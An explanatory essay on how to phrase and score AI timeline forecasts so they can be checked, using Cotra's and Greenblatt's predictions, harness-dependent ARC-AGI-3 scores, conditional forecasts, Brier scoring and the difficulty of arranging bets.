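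One of Cotra's January 2026 forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, is a good example of careful wording. She was about 80% confident that by the end of the year no AI would win the video game *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player. To count, the AI must not have trained on guides to the game, must use general-purpose software, and must get the same time to learn as a person. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed to a demonstration in which the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model beat one randomised challenge in the game. Cotra's wording requires a win rate, so a single win isn't enough. If she had written "AI can beat *Slay the Spire 2*", people could now argue over whether it had happened.

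### Greenblatt's version of "powerful AI"

Greenblatt turned Amodei's description into three abilities:

- AI can do all or virtually all AI research and development, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory.
- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in America.

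He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, which is a generous reading of "early 2027". He thinks employees of AI companies could tell fairly easily whether AI research had been automated. The other two abilities would take longer to judge, and the public might have to wait for evidence if a company did not release its best system.

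This makes it easier to show that Anthropic was wrong than that it was right. For example, if AI could do nearly all AI research in July 2027 but couldn't replace most accountants, both sides could claim they were right.

Anthropic never gave a probability for powerful AI by early 2027, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. His own estimate was 6%. Meeting that date would require much faster progress than the trends he considered, and he thought such progress would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough of a kind that happens about once a decade.

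He also worked out what people should see before March 2027 if powerful AI were to arrive then. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI reaches a similar level in September 2027, and compressed the remaining time to about 60% of its length.

| Month | Expected inside the leading company if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes one-day tasks |
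| June 2026 | Almost three times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About five times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row. He also wrote that if June 2026 matched its row, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% and put his median at the start of 2031.

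AI has progressed faster than he expected, but not as fast as the table requires. According to Redwood Research, METR's trend pointed to an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but an early version of Mythos reached 3.1 hours in May. However, as of early December there is no public sign that AI does virtually all research engineering at any company, and METR found in November that AI at Anthropic mostly worked as an assistant.

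Greenblatt could identify his mistake because he had written his expectations down. In an April post for Redwood Research, he admitted that he had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be only about four times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than 20 times. He shortened his timelines this spring after lengthening them in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged full automation of AI research within three years about half as likely as he had at the start of that year.

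### What if the company fired everyone?

Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2026. Her test is whether firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Unlike a benchmark score, this test measures how much the company still needs people. It also covers everything the staff do, so an AI that writes excellent code but can't choose experiments would fail.

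But no company will fire its researchers to find out, so somebody has to estimate the result, and the wording leaves them many choices. The test doesn't specify a period, and Cotra thinks today's agents would get badly stuck within weeks if they had to work alone. A company might therefore pass over the first fortnight and fail over a year. Whoever makes the estimate would also have to decide which company leads and which benchmarks are relevant.

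The 25% threshold also compares AI working alone with AI and people working together, and the pace of that combination changes as AI improves. Suppose AI and staff together make progress five times as fast as the staff did before they had AI, and AI alone would make progress three times as fast. Firing everyone would then slow progress by 40%, so the company would fail the test even though its AI could do three times as much research as the whole staff once did.

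Cotra warns on Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median wait for someone who expects it within a few years. The choice of definition matters less for Greenblatt, whose probabilities of parity and of full automation by the end of 2028 differ by only about four percentage points. He defines parity as the point when a company would do better to fire all its researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Because the AI of 2020 won't improve, that comparison is easier to keep constant.

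In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Their opinions are useful evidence, but 16 of the developer's own employees shouldn't be the only judges of a public forecast.

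A company could partly test the claim without firing anyone by giving similar research goals to teams of AI agents and to teams of people and AI agents. It would assign the goals at random, give both kinds of team the same computing power, and have outsiders compare the results after three months.

### One model, two scores

A claim about a benchmark score can be hard to check, because the same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games.

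The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

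In July, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Both harnesses are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and the adapter is closer to what customers get. Suppose somebody had forecast an 80% chance that an AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. On Astra's release day, an AI had reached that score with the adapter but not with the Standard harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

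The human standard is ambiguous as well. "Human level" could mean solving every game, which ARC Prize points out people can do, or scoring 48% on the public games, which OpenAI estimates the average tester did. A claim that AI is cheaper than people would also be ambiguous. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, but it calculates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

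Even a perfect score with an agreed harness wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize says it isn't making that claim, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Three claims in place of one

The loose claim combines at least three predictions. The table gives a checkable version of each, with the year left for the reader to fill in.

| | Remote-work claim | Research claim | Output claim |
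|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | By the end of ____, AI matches experts at most remote work | By the end of ____, AI surpasses experts at AI research | By the end of ____, AI does more work than 100 million professionals |
| Measure | AI and experienced staff complete the same 1,000 real assignments from 50 occupations, and clients grade them blind | AI-only teams and a leading company's best researchers pursue the same goals for three months with equal computing power | Hours professionals would need to produce the AI work that customers accept, estimated from audited samples |
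| Threshold | In 40 of the 50 occupations, AI does at least as well on half the assignments, for no more than the staff's pay | AI-only teams get better results on two-thirds of the goals | 180 billion hours a year |
| Early sign for | AI runs a small business for six months as profitably as a human manager | Projects for which people set only the overall goal produce results that the company uses | Accepted hours double within a year |
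| Early sign against | Scores rise on tests a computer can mark but not on work that takes human judgement | Projects stall when people stop choosing the experiments | The number of agents rises much faster than accepted hours |

In the trial of the research claim, the human team should use only the AI tools of 2020. Otherwise the standard would rise with every new model, as it does in Cotra's test. This restriction makes the trial expensive, and some researchers would refuse to give up their tools for three months.

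The 180 billion hours are 100 million people working 1,800 hours each. Revenue would be easier to measure but much harder to interpret. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. If a professional costs $90,000 a year and AI does the same work for a tenth of the price, $200 billion buys the work of about 22 million people. At a hundredth of the price, it buys the work of about 220 million. The output claim would be false at the first price and true at the second, with the same revenue.

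No version of the risk argument requires all three claims. Karnofsky's version, in which AIs overpower people by outnumbering them, requires something close to both the remote-work claim and the output claim. MIRI's version requires superintelligence. The research claim is the best early evidence for that, but only if better research leads to much more capable AI instead of running into bottlenecks. Carlsmith's first premise is about AI that plans and is very good at things like hacking and persuasion, so his argument could succeed before AI met any of the three thresholds. The research claim is probably the most useful one to track for readers who care mainly about the danger, because it could change the other two fastest.

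### Forecasts that assume no halt

Each of the three claims also needs a condition about policy. Greenblatt says that his April forecasts probably leave out aggressive government action to slow AI, and that this may be a mistake. The usual solution is a conditional forecast, such as "a 40% chance by 2030 if there is no binding halt", which goes unscored if a halt happens.

The condition has to specify what counts as a halt, such as a law or treaty that stops the largest training runs in the United States or China for at least six months. A company's decision to delay one model wouldn't count.

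A subtler problem is that governments are more likely to halt AI if it is advancing quickly. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. If nobody intervenes, AI has a 70% chance of meeting the research claim by 2030 in the fast case and a 10% chance in the slow case. The chance of a halt that would prevent this is 50% in the fast case and 10% in the slow case.

- If a halt were impossible, the chance of meeting the claim would be 40%.
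- Among the futures in which no halt happens, it is 31%, because many of the fast ones have dropped out.
- Counting every future, it is 22%.

A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly publish any of the three numbers. "Assuming no slowdown" could mean 40% or 31%, so the forecaster should specify whether they are imagining a world where nobody can halt AI or counting only the futures where nobody does.

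### Scoring, and why to forecast every year

Here are the Brier scores (lower is better) that the 50% Greenblatt attributed to Anthropic and his own 6% would earn in July 2027.

| Forecast | Score if powerful AI hasn't arrived | Score if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6% | 0.0036 | 0.8836 |

Greenblatt risks a terrible score for the chance of a very good one. His forecast scores better on average if the true chance is below about 28%.

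A single result is weak evidence, since something with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. If someone trusted both forecasts equally, a "no" should raise their confidence that Greenblatt's is the better one to about 65%. Four independent questions with the same two probabilities, all resolving "no", would raise it to about 93%. Milestones in AI aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller, but several results are still stronger evidence than one, which makes forecasts for each year useful. Yearly forecasts can also be checked while there is still time to act on the results.

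The yearly questions shouldn't all be about extreme events. If 2026 ends without near-full automation of AI research, Cotra's 10% will score 0.01 and a sceptic's 1% would score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, so they hardly separate the two views. Her list for 2026 therefore also has ten everyday tasks, five she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five she thought it probably wouldn't. She was about 80% confident in each. If she is right about eight of the ten, her average score will be 0.16.

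Checking Cotra's forecasts for 2025 also showed how easily a measure can cause confusion. She had predicted that AI companies' revenue would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and the official answer was $30.5 billion. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. The total for the year was close to $17 billion, and she at first thought she had misread the question as asking for that. A friend of hers also thought the starting figure should have been $6.4 billion. Both definitions of revenue are sensible, but their answers differ by almost a factor of two.

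### Why bets are hard to arrange

A bet makes people take a forecast seriously, but bets on short timelines seldom happen. In a comment on Cotra's January article, forum user Vasco Grilo offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed consequences. In March he asked Cotra for her forecast of unemployment among software engineers. Nobody appears to have answered either comment. The forum's staff had copied the articles from her blog, so she may never have seen the offer.

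Someone who bets that AI will arrive soon may find that money is worth little by the time they win. One solution is for the sceptic to pay now and get the money back with interest if AI doesn't arrive. Grilo pointed out the difficulty when he asked for a bet that would suit both him and Cotra, given that they could invest their money and Cotra could take out loans.

Suppose the sceptic pays $1,000 today and gets a larger sum back in three years if AI hasn't arrived. The sceptic could have earned 5% a year elsewhere and sees a 5% chance of losing, so the repayment has to be at least $1,219. The other bettor could instead borrow $1,000 from a bank at 7% a year and repay $1,225. If money loses its value once AI arrives, the bank loan is as good as the bet, so the other bettor should agree to repay the sceptic at most $1,225. That leaves $6 for them to share, ignoring the risk that somebody refuses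 to pay.

People also struggle to agree on the terms of a bet. When Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, a reader of Astral Codex Ten offered to bet $3,000 against his $1,000 that employment in knowledge work wouldn't be collapsing by the end of that year. Even if the bet had been about AGI itself, he would only have broken even on average at those odds. But it was about employment, and he had given only a 25% chance that AI would take over half of knowledge work within three years of being able to do it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 6% by 2030, and at that probability he would lose $750 on average.

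Another reader was willing to risk $1,000 to win $1 that AI wouldn't replace 90% of knowledge workers by 2027, but he first wanted to know what counted as knowledge work, whether to count people or types of job, what "replace" meant and who would hold the money. These are sensible questions, and settling them takes work before anyone can agree to a bet. So unwillingness to bet is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe their own forecast.

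### Do precise tests miss what matters?

Tests are easiest to check when the work is tidy. Wiblin thinks the difference between tidy and messy work is one of the biggest open questions about when AGI will arrive. As AI takes over coding, people at AI companies spend more of their time on other work, which may be much harder to test. Wiblin describes attempts to test AI on messy work, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. These tests are closer to real jobs than any benchmark, but two businesses are a very small sample.

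A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that any threshold short of 100% is meaningless, because when AI does 90% of a job, people concentrate on the other 10%, which becomes more valuable. He has a point about employment. But AI that does 90% of AI research could still speed up that research a lot, so a threshold below 100% can matter a great deal for the risk.

The best reply to these objections is to combine several imperfect tests. Suppose an AI that can do a job is three times as likely to pass each test as one that can't. Someone who is 20% confident that an AI can do the job should become about 43% confident after it passes one test and 87% confident after it passes three. This works only if the tests have different weaknesses. If all three use tidy problems with checkable answers, an AI that is good only at such problems will pass them all, and confidence should stay close to 43%.

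The Epoch Capabilities Index is the measure of progress Wiblin cares about most. It covers about 40 benchmarks, so it protects against a quirk in any one of them, such as an unusual harness, but not against a weakness that most of them share. Combining different kinds of evidence is better. For 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue growth, so anyone who checked only one of the two would have misjudged her forecasts.

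Four tests could be used to check the remote-work claim: the blind trial, a larger trial of AI-run businesses, an audit of the work customers accept, and a check on whether companies can leave whole projects to AI for a month. The forecaster could count the claim as true if AI passes any three. The forecaster has to publish this rule before the results come in, or each side will choose the tests that suit it.
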